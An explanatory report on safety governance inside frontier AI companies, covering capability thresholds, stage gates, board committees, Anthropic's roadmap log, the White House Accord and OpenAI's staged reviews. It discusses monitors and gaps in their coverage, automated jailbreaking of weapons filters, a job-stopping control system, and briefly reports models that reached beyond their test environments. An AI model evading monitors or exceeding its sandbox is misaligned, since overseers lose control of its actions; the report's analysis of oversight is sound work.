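# Safety milestones and board oversight inside AI companies

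## Milestones, gates, sponsors and boards in an AI company

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of the safety oversight of those models themselves. They write down which abilities would make a model dangerous and test for them. They also set deadlines for improving safeguards, review a model before giving more people access to it, and report on this work to a board of directors. Some of the terms they use for these practices are decades old.

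A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the level of capability this requires changes every few months, lawmakers define the term by the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its scope follows those legal definitions. It is a *safety framework*, a company's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its models. "Severe" here includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*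 (2025).

Nine of those twelve policies contained *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so OpenAI runs proxy tests. In some cases, the company has treated a model as having crossed the threshold because it could not rule that out.

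*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often before the public gets it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ranked internal use of frontier models among the company's highest-risk work, together with frontier training runs, because both can connect advanced capabilities to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Companies' safety policies were slow to cover internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer, urged companies to extend their frameworks explicitly to internal use and to test models beforehand for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers do not share. OpenAI's governance framework still covers internal use only "in some cases".

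### Three things called milestones

Company announcements use "milestone", or something close to it, for three quite different events.

One kind of milestone is a project goal, a stated result that a team must reach, usually with a target date and a test of completion. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of such goals. In February 2026 the company set a goal of world-class internal red-teaming, which means attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. The test was whether the findings would be more substantial than those from its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026.

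A model can also cross a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The crossing matters because of the duties it triggers; no safety team set out to achieve it, and it had no deadline.

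OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes three stages in a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The day staff outside the research environment first get to use a model is a milestone in the loose sense that it starts a new stage, and the company chooses when that happens.

These events can trigger one another. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, whereas the earlier rule had covered only training and tests. The suspected threshold crossing therefore created project work, and OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until engineers had moved them into environments that met the new standard. "Threshold" and "stage" can name the other events, so it is clearest to use "milestone" only for the project goal.

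### Where staged review comes from

A *gate* is a review that a model or project must pass before it moves to the next stage. Robert Cooper, a management scholar at McMaster University in Canada, developed the best-known version for new products in the 1980s, according to *Stage-Gate*, a guide from the British innovation network KTN. A manufacturer has more ideas than money, and most of the ideas are bad, but it cannot tell which until it has spent something on them. Cooper divided the path from idea to launch into stages, each more expensive than the last, and put a decision before each. Syracuse University's *The Evolution of StageGate* compares this to buying a series of options, because management pays for one stage at a time and uses what the team learns in it to decide whether to pay for the next. In *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, Cooper cites industry studies in which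 about 75% of US product developers used some form of the method.

NASA introduced a similar device, called "key decision points." According to NASA Goddard's *7120.5D*, a digest of the agency's project rules for staff at one of its centers, NASA did so in response to criticism from the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, and from other independent reviewers. The points were meant to "force a conscious decision" by management on whether a project was ready to go on. A project with signed contracts and a hired workforce will continue unless somebody stops it, and it can pass from design into construction without anyone having quite decided that it should.

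Cooper's gates protect the company's money, while NASA's protect the mission and the taxpayer. Safety decisions at an AI company's gates are harder because decision-makers must also weigh harm to people who are neither customers nor investors, and the commercial case will usually favor going ahead. These gates resemble Cooper's and NASA's in form, but OpenAI traces its own approach to METR's proposal, industry practice and general risk-management standards.

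### The anatomy of a gate

A proper gate has four parts: evidence that a team submits, criteria for judging it, a named decision-maker, and a set of possible outcomes. The table draws on Stage-Gate's official description of the method, NASA's systems engineering handbook (2019), and the project directive that NASA (2024) issued that December.

| Part | Stage-Gate | NASA key decision point |
|---|---|---|
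| Evidence | The project team's synthesis of what it learned in the last stage | Project documents and a briefing from an independent review board |
| Criteria | Strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, core competencies, financial reward against risk | Fit with agency goals, management approach, technical approach, cost and schedule, other resources, risk management |
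| Decider | A group of business leaders from different departments, the "gatekeepers" | One official, the "Decision Authority" |
| Outcomes | Go, kill, hold, or recycle (repeat the stage) | Go, go with conditions to clear by an agreed date, try again after repairs, or termination |

NASA is the stricter of the two about evidence, since both the project's manager and a board independent of the project assess it. The most demanding form of evidence is a *safety case*, used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration the company is building towards, so for now its gates rely on less demanding evidence, namely test results, red-team reports and expert judgment.

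Criteria are useful only if someone sets them before the results arrive. In an example from KTN, the team must deliver a forecast of market growth, and the criterion is a rate of at least 6%. Safety criteria are seldom that precise. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that would signal a possible threshold crossing, but the final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Such judgment is probably unavoidable when the tests are only proxies, but it leaves room for wishful thinking by people who want to release the model.

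Each gate needs a named decision-maker. For NASA's largest projects (those that cost more than $2 billion, carry people or contain significant radioactive material), the agency's Associate Administrator makes the decision or delegates it. The parties with supporting responsibilities then sign a Decision Memorandum, so there is a signed record if the project later goes wrong. The memorandum sets out the terms on which the project continues and how far its plans may change without new approval.

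At a gate, an AI company can let a model go forward, hold it, send it back for rework, or stop it. OpenAI reported a rework and a hold in the summer of 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the rework. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff ran into failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In August it disclosed the hold, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still waiting. Neither case shows a gate catching a problem on schedule. The July failures surfaced after staff had the model, and the August pause followed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra.

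Gates also weaken over time. Mind Tools, a management training site, warns against letting gate meetings turn into project reviews or milestone checks. In a gate meeting, someone has the power to stop the project. If people can't remember any outcome other than "go", the company is holding a status meeting.

### Boards, managers and self-binding

A *sponsor* is the senior person accountable for a project's resources and result. The sponsor gets the engineers and computing time, and has to explain if the work is late. Sponsors belong to management, which means the chief executive and the people below who run the company day to day.

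A board of directors sits above management. It typically appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, approves the largest decisions, and oversees the business without running it. Directors meet periodically and depend heavily on what managers choose to tell them. Because a full board has little time for any one subject, it may hand an area such as safety to a *board committee*, a small group of directors, which counts as independent if none of them is an executive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management makes the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Management ordinarily makes gate decisions, and how far a board can overrule them differs between companies.

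AI companies in a race build oversight that slows them down partly because they must. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, exists to meet legal requirements. But companies also give their own reasons, and Anthropic describes its public goals as a "forcing function". Many of the goals need people from departments with different bosses, and a published commitment helps them work together. Anthropic also hopes that other developers will copy the goals. Writing criteria early also makes them awkward to relax later, when a launch date is set.

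A company can rewrite its own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked this change to competitive pressure. Anthropic went further in the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the company dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that some promises make sense only if rivals match them, since otherwise the careful company falls behind and safety suffers too. GovAI adds that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and that the new roadmap goals are non-binding.

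That argument has some force, but it would excuse almost any retreat, so it deserves caution. Joint pledges are one way around the problem. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed one, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. There is also some evidence that a company will make real sacrifices on its own. OpenAI reported that the new security standards of summer 2026 brought great cost and delay to its frontier research, and estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. But it accepted these burdens just after an incident, so they are weaker evidence of how it would behave in a quiet year with a rival about to launch.

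### One project, from proposal to board report

At a hypothetical AI company, engineers let an unreleased model write and run code overnight. A security engineer notices that nobody reviews what it did. She proposes a monitor, a second AI system that checks every session and wakes a person if the model tries to access something off limits.

The head of security becomes the sponsor. He gets six engineers and a share of the computing budget, and he signs the written milestone. By June 30, the monitor must cover every session in which the model can run code and catch at least 95 of 100 attacks that a red team plants. If the milestone had been to "strengthen monitoring by summer", he could have declared success at any time.

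In mid-June the team reaches its gate. Coverage looks complete, but the monitor has caught only 81 of 100 attacks. The sponsor asks for a go decision and promises to fix the rest later. The risk officer who makes the decision does not report to the sponsor, and chooses rework. The team returns on July 21, three weeks late, with a score of 96.

Meanwhile, the model has reached its own gate. Tests suggest that it may have crossed the company's cyber threshold, and the safety framework allows wider internal deployment of such a model only if monitoring is working. So the product team, which has promised the model to customers for August, spends three weeks waiting for another team's safety project, and the pressure to accept 81 is greatest during this wait.

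*Internal audit* is a team that checks whether controls work. It is independent of the people who run them and reports to the board. Its staff then draw 200 sessions at random and find nine that the monitor did not cover, because one research group had been running the model on a separate cluster. The sponsor had reported full coverage in good faith.

The board's safety committee receives four pages covering the milestone, its original and actual dates, both test scores, the audit finding, and the gate decision with the name of the person who made it. One director asks who else has a separate cluster. Depending on the company's founding documents, the committee may be able to hold the model back until it gets an answer, or it may only be able to ask. If the directors never ask and the model does damage from that cluster, a court may examine why they didn't. An outside evaluator could have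 found the same gap if the company had given them access to the cluster, while an inspector with powers like those of nuclear plant inspectors would not have needed the company's permission.

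## Dated safety goals and who grades them

The security chief in that example had to meet a numerical target by a fixed date, and someone who did not report to him judged the result. Published safety goals are seldom so exact, and the company that writes them usually also grades them. Anthropic (2026) posts a dated log of changes alongside its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, safeguards, alignment and public policy, so outsiders can check at least some of the grading. In December 2026, the six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, committed to another set of dates.

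### How Anthropic words a goal

The red-teaming goal concerned jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, in this case the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The goal's original text, which Anthropic keeps in a public archive, opens with a reason: the company's bug bounty has hundreds of participants, but a hostile state could assign a large team to breaking its safeguards. Anthropic would compare its own findings with the bounty's in a written report. It stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, since it had a technical path in mind but regarded the work as research that might stall.

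The confidence level helps a reader tell ambitious goals from easy ones. Anthropic was "highly confident" that by April 1 it could write an internal report on data retention and start one to three ambitious security projects, both of which needed little beyond a decision and some staff time. For its alignment goal, it had high confidence in most of the testing but only moderate confidence in the part that relied on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Over several years these labels could be scored for accuracy, as weather forecasts are, but eight months is too short for that.

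Anthropic publishes a redacted Roadmap, leaving out details that would reveal intellectual property or give attackers too much information about its defenses. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the full version. The Trust elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Employees are the most important of these readers because they can compare the full goals with what they see at work. For example, one security goal is to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list. If parts of that list are secret, only insiders can count how many improvements were made.

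Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the rules for changing a goal. The company may revise the Roadmap, but will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it could not meet it. It must also discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, periodic public assessments of the dangers its models pose. When it completes or meaningfully alters a goal, it archives the old wording and adds a dated entry to the log. Some entries are trivial, such as the one for July 29, which corrects a typo in a deadline.

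### The log from February to October 2026

Anthropic made twelve entries in the log between April 2 and October 19, five of them on the last day. As of November 24, it had added no more, and the goal due on December 15 was still open.

| Goal | Target date | Completion test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention principles | April 1, 2026 | Write an internal report, then set a new goal or announce that there will be none | Completed; report finished March 29, no new goal |
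| Launch "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Choose and begin one to three projects | Completed; logged April 2 |
| Moonshot: extreme-security environment, Phase 1 | May 15, then September 30, 2026 | Inventory of components, with preliminary costs and timelines | Delayed 138 days, then "broadly achieved" |
| Moonshot: verifying which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Working prototype | Completed |
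| Roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Publish policy proposals | Completed; logged July 8 |
| World-class internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Findings more substantial than the bug bounty's | Completed October 6 |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution (alignment) | October 1, 2026 | Several, including checks on training data and tests of the audits | Retired October 19 |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Publish it | Pending |
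| Automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | Effective investigations with little or no human involvement | Pending |
| "Eyes on everything" inside the company | January 1, 2027 | Central records of critical AI development, searched by AI | Pending |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Publish a proposal, or explain why not | Pending |
| Leveling up security across the board | July 1, 2027 | A strong majority of listed improvements | Pending |

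Six of the seven goals Anthropic closed count as completed. That is a good rate, but the goals were very unequal, and the company could meet three of the six by writing, starting or publishing something.

The most instructive entry is the extreme-security environment, a project to learn how Anthropic's work would change, and how much it would slow down, if the company defended itself against the best-resourced attackers in the world. Anthropic planned to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale, with a few restricted remote connections and matching physical security. Phase 1, the inventory and cost analysis, was due on May 15. On May 5, Anthropic moved the date to September 30, explaining that it would rather assign the people to its broader security goal, where it expected larger benefits. That may well have been the right decision, but outsiders can't tell whether the team chose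 other priorities or could not finish.

In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had built prototype environments and an inventory of the controls it needed, but it had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work". The prototypes went beyond Phase 1, which strictly required only an inventory and an analysis. But without the physical controls, the work fell short of the project Anthropic had described since February.

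The project seems to have changed Anthropic's view of isolated networks. In May, after initial discussions, the company was skeptical that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". This change is better evidence that the work was useful than the grade is. As a result of the second moonshot, Anthropic now attaches a digital signature to all model output that moves through its internal systems, to detect whether an attacker has swapped or altered a model. So far the signatures have caught one harmless fault.

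The red-teaming result is the clearest success in the log. Anthropic built an automated system and tested it against three generations of its biological weapons filters, using the same eight questions it had given bounty hunters between April 20 and September 11. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic finished 87 days early, but it met a narrower test than the one it had set. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, and the published comparison covers only biological ones.

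The alignment goal had a more mixed result. It was a set of promises tied to Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave. The company kept the public Constitution current, measured its models against it and used interpretability in its assessments. It also tested its audits on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". To meet another promise, Anthropic checked a sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution, but it stopped doing so routinely after finding nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later re-run also flagged nothing.

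A check that never finds anything may be redundant, in which case dropping it is sensible, or it may be missing problems. The usual way to tell is to plant bad data and see whether the check catches it, but Anthropic did not mention any such test in its update. The company retired the whole goal 18 days after its target date, without calling it met or missed, and said it would think further about which alignment goals are effective. No dated alignment goal has replaced it, which leaves a gap in the part of the Roadmap about models causing harm on their own.

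### From a promise to pause to public goals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a much harsher penalty for late safety work. It required a set of protections for each level of dangerous capability, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if a model reached the next level before that level's protections were ready. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment and introduced the Roadmap.

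Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival on track to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers still took the commitment as binding, and Anthropic did little to correct them.

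Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if a careful company stops alone, it falls behind and the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it is preparing for it. The current policy therefore has one column for what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and another for what the whole industry ought to do. At a higher capability level, the old policy would have required Anthropic to have security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. The current policy puts that level of security in the industry column. Anthropic has also promised to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them.

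Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, makes a different argument, about how rules affect the people who work under them. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop training, and everyone assessing the model knew this. Karnofsky does not think their judgments were unreasonable, but he describes enormous pressure to conclude that the model lacked the ability or that protections were on track.

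Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would have persuaded anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could remain that uncertain for years. If it stopped work during that time, Karnofsky expects that governments would see the pause as a false alarm.

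Karnofsky argues that a public target works as a "forcing function" when it is ambitious and within reach, just as a runner goes faster chasing a personal best than a world record. His example is resistance to jailbreaks. To achieve it, engineers had to build filters into live products, other staff had to handle complaints from blocked customers and rule on requests for exemptions, and partners who sold the models elsewhere had to run the same filters. They all cooperated because the company had stated the goal. The goal of protecting against the best state-backed attackers did not have this effect, because it was so far off that staff could only gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline remained distant.

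Karnofsky's success story happened under the old policy, when a missed target could in theory stop the company. It is good evidence that public goals can move an organization, but much weaker evidence that they will when the penalty is, as he puts it, embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. He admits this is an open question, though he believes staff were responding mainly to the declared goal, since nobody had really sacrificed everything else to it. The log so far fits either view. Anthropic finished the red-teaming early, but when two security goals needed the same people, one slipped by four and a half months with no visible consequences for anyone.

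GovAI's analysts first reacted negatively to the change but ended up moderately favorable. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something in exchange. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they thought dropping the promise also meant losing a signal that governments may believe, which a company sends when it stops work despite serious harm to its own business. Governments will not respond the same way to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and defends deployment anyway. The analysts also worried that other companies would drop their own promises without adopting anything like the Roadmap.

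### The company as its own examiner

GovAI's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. The log contains some examples of why this matters.

Anthropic wrote two of its goals so that almost any outcome would satisfy them. The data retention goal required a report, then either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none, and Anthropic chose the announcement. It can meet the January goal on the pace of AI development by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it has not. Such goals still have some value because they make people think about a question by a certain date.

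Rewording a goal can also loosen it without moving its date. The February text committed Anthropic to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July the company changed this to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new version, and logged the change as a clarification. Since a company may train on a document for months before it deploys the result, the public could now wait much longer to read it. Counting from deployment may be reasonable, since no user uses a model trained on the new text until then. But readers would have to compare the two versions to see that the commitment is looser.

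In fairness, anyone can make that comparison, because Anthropic keeps both versions online. It also volunteered the two admissions that count most against it, about physical security and the limited testing of its audits. Employees who have the full Roadmap can anonymously report possible violations of the policy. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has complied with its main procedural commitments, but a company can follow every procedure and still set itself easy goals.

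GovAI suggests some easy improvements, such as setting a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals and requiring board sign-off before the company deploys models above a certain capability. A minimum staffing level would have been useful in May, when the moonshot team's resources went elsewhere. A simpler step would be for someone outside the company to grade each closed goal against its original wording. Such a grader would probably have marked the alignment goal "partly met".

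### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the Accord in September made broader promises, with less detail. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Donald Trump, as did OpenAI's president. Several other executives attended the meeting and did not sign, among them Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text runs to about a page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits":

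1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
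4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Infosecurity Magazine connects the words about hacking to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models had reached beyond their test environments. The layered design makes sense because people who run a control are badly placed to notice that it has failed.

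The signatories "believe each company should implement" the layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticizes this wording. Its writer used to negotiate agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", since nobody can ever show that a company broke such a promise. The criticism is slightly too strong, because the Accord also declares that the companies "are committed to doing this", but it sets no deadline.

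The dates came on December 3, after the signatories met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company accepted. (The December list has SpaceX where the September one had xAI, both Elon Musk's companies.)

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
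| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The goal in the last row is worded less firmly than the rest. According to the White House statement quoted by Reuters, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company whose directors don't meet in January can still claim to have complied.

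The order of the dates is also odd. Each company hires its auditor up to a month before it needs any minimum standards, so the auditor may have little to audit against at first. The board committee must meet by the same date that the standards are due. A committee that meets on time can therefore confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a document, but it will have almost no evidence on whether the controls work. This would matter less if the auditors had a later deadline for their findings, but Stan points out that no date is set for them to finish.

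Other omissions date from September. The Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, although the companies did agree to meet regularly to work out standards. They need not publish what their auditors find, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that they face no penalty for ignoring the Accord. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, points out that the text leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. The psychologist Gary Marcus notes in the same article that the text does not mention slowing development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for weeks earlier. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally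 binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The signatories defended the Accord as a beginning, with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling reporters "this is a start". Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies' self-policing, and said the work should be left to them because it is very hard for outsiders to get into models this complex. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports these remarks alongside the opposite view from Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risk. Trump is right about the complexity, but that is a reason to give outsiders more time and access, since the Accord's own third layer depends on their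 being able to do the job.

### Taking a step and lowering a risk

Nearly every promise in the Roadmap and the Accord is a promise to do something, such as write a report, hire an auditor, or hold a meeting. Companies like such promises because keeping them is within their control, and outsiders like them because a missed date is easy to see. Showing that these actions make anyone safer requires different evidence.

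| Promise | Proof that the company took the step | Evidence that risk fell |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | A signed contract | The auditor finds faults, the company repairs them, and a repeat test confirms the repairs |
| Outdo the bug bounty | Wins in 23 of 24 comparisons | The same automated attacker needs longer to break each new generation of filters |
| Keep central records of AI development | Records exist for every critical system | Staff plant violations and the analysis catches them |
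| Convene a board committee | Minutes of the meeting | The directors order a change, and a later check finds it in place |

The red-teaming goal shows how wide the gap can be between meeting a goal and improving safety. Anthropic's system won by finding better ways through the filters than any human had submitted. By itself, that result only reveals weaknesses in the filters, and safety improves only when engineers fix them. Anthropic probably already has the data to show whether they are doing so, since it ran the same eight questions against three successive generations of the filters. If the newest generation took longest to break through, or let the least information out, that would be direct evidence of progress. The October update gives only the number of wins. The company plans a longer account, and those figures would be the most useful addition to it.

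Evidence about outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose a company's monitor caught 60 of 100 planted intrusions in November and 90 in February. The monitor has improved, but if the company also released a far more capable model in January, the danger may still have grown, and the planted intrusions may look nothing like what the new model would try. So promises to take specific steps are still worth having, because they are the part that outsiders can enforce, and because nobody could collect the better evidence about outcomes without an auditor or a set of records.

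### How earlier promises fared

One of the Accord's two notable predecessors was a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, including security testing before release and protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. More companies joined later. The commitments were more detailed than the Accord, as Homeland Security News Wire notes, but most had no deadline. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The companies earned about half the available points on average, and under a fifth for protecting weights. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company with a low score may still guard its weights well, but two years after the first commitments the public could not tell whether the companies had kept their word.

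At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR counted twelve published policies in March 2025, including some from companies that signed up later, so a number of the original sixteen missed the deadline. Still, the deadline appears to have worked fairly well, since several of the frameworks came out in the final weeks before Paris.

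The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Anthropic, one of the signatories, removed the equivalent commitment from its own policy less than two years later. The easier promise, to publish a document by a set date, held up better than this promise to stop. Nearly all of the December deadlines under the Accord are of the easier kind, and the companies will probably meet most of them.

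Easy promises can still have lasting effects. GovAI says the voluntary frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California now requires large frontier developers to publish the kind of document that companies voluntarily promised in Seoul.

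## Safety reviews between training and release

A company's promise to stop is hardest to keep when it has a powerful model almost ready to use. OpenAI was in this position several times between August and November 2026, so its record is a fair test of how well safety reviews work under pressure.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. In research, the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep attacking the sandbox to test its security. Once staff start using a model for practical work, they can connect it to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Isolation then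 provides much less protection, so OpenAI has to rely more on monitoring and on the model's own good behavior.

During the research stage, researchers must also link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November, gives each job an ID and checks that ID whenever the job requests output from a model. It starts refusing all of a job's requests at most 35 seconds after a decision to stop it. If Control Room fails, every job stops. Full safety cases are still an aspiration, so these documents are probably much less detailed than a nuclear plant's safety case.

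| Gate | Evidence | Who reviews it | Who decides | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an agentic research job | A safety case | Unclear from public accounts | Unclear from public accounts | The job runs until it ends or someone stops it |
| Research to internal deployment | Alignment tests and, for the most dangerous models, proof of safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group, in at least some cases | Company leadership, where the Preparedness Framework applies | Internal use, or a block until the model or its safeguards improve |
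| Internal to external deployment | A report on capabilities and a report on safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Release, more tests, release on narrower terms, or no release |

Outsiders know least about the safety review between training and release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, mentions an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, but gives no pass mark. In November the company wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not establish how many internal deployments the group looks at.

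### High and Critical capabilities

The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. The definitions below condense OpenAI's.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
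| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering of a biological threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
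| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI generally requires a model rated High to have safeguards against misuse before release and strong security during development. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. The exception is self-improvement, where a High rating requires only the strong security.

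OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Its rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could no longer rule out that its model Astra had become Critical. The framework still described safeguards only for High models. OpenAI wrote new security requirements for Astra and allowed training and testing that already met them to continue.

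OpenAI could reasonably argue that it specified a Critical standard when it wrote those requirements, so the halt no longer applied. But the framework did not include such a standard, and only the company can confirm whether anyone had written and approved one before Astra's development continued.

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates back to 2023, when the Critical thresholds were still hypothetical. OpenAI wants the new version to combine its safeguards for training and deployment, and it intends to involve outside organizations. It does not appear to have published a finished version by early December. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model on September 3 under rules it had already decided were too narrow.

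### Who recommends and who decides

Before a release, OpenAI's staff compile a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also gets a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains.

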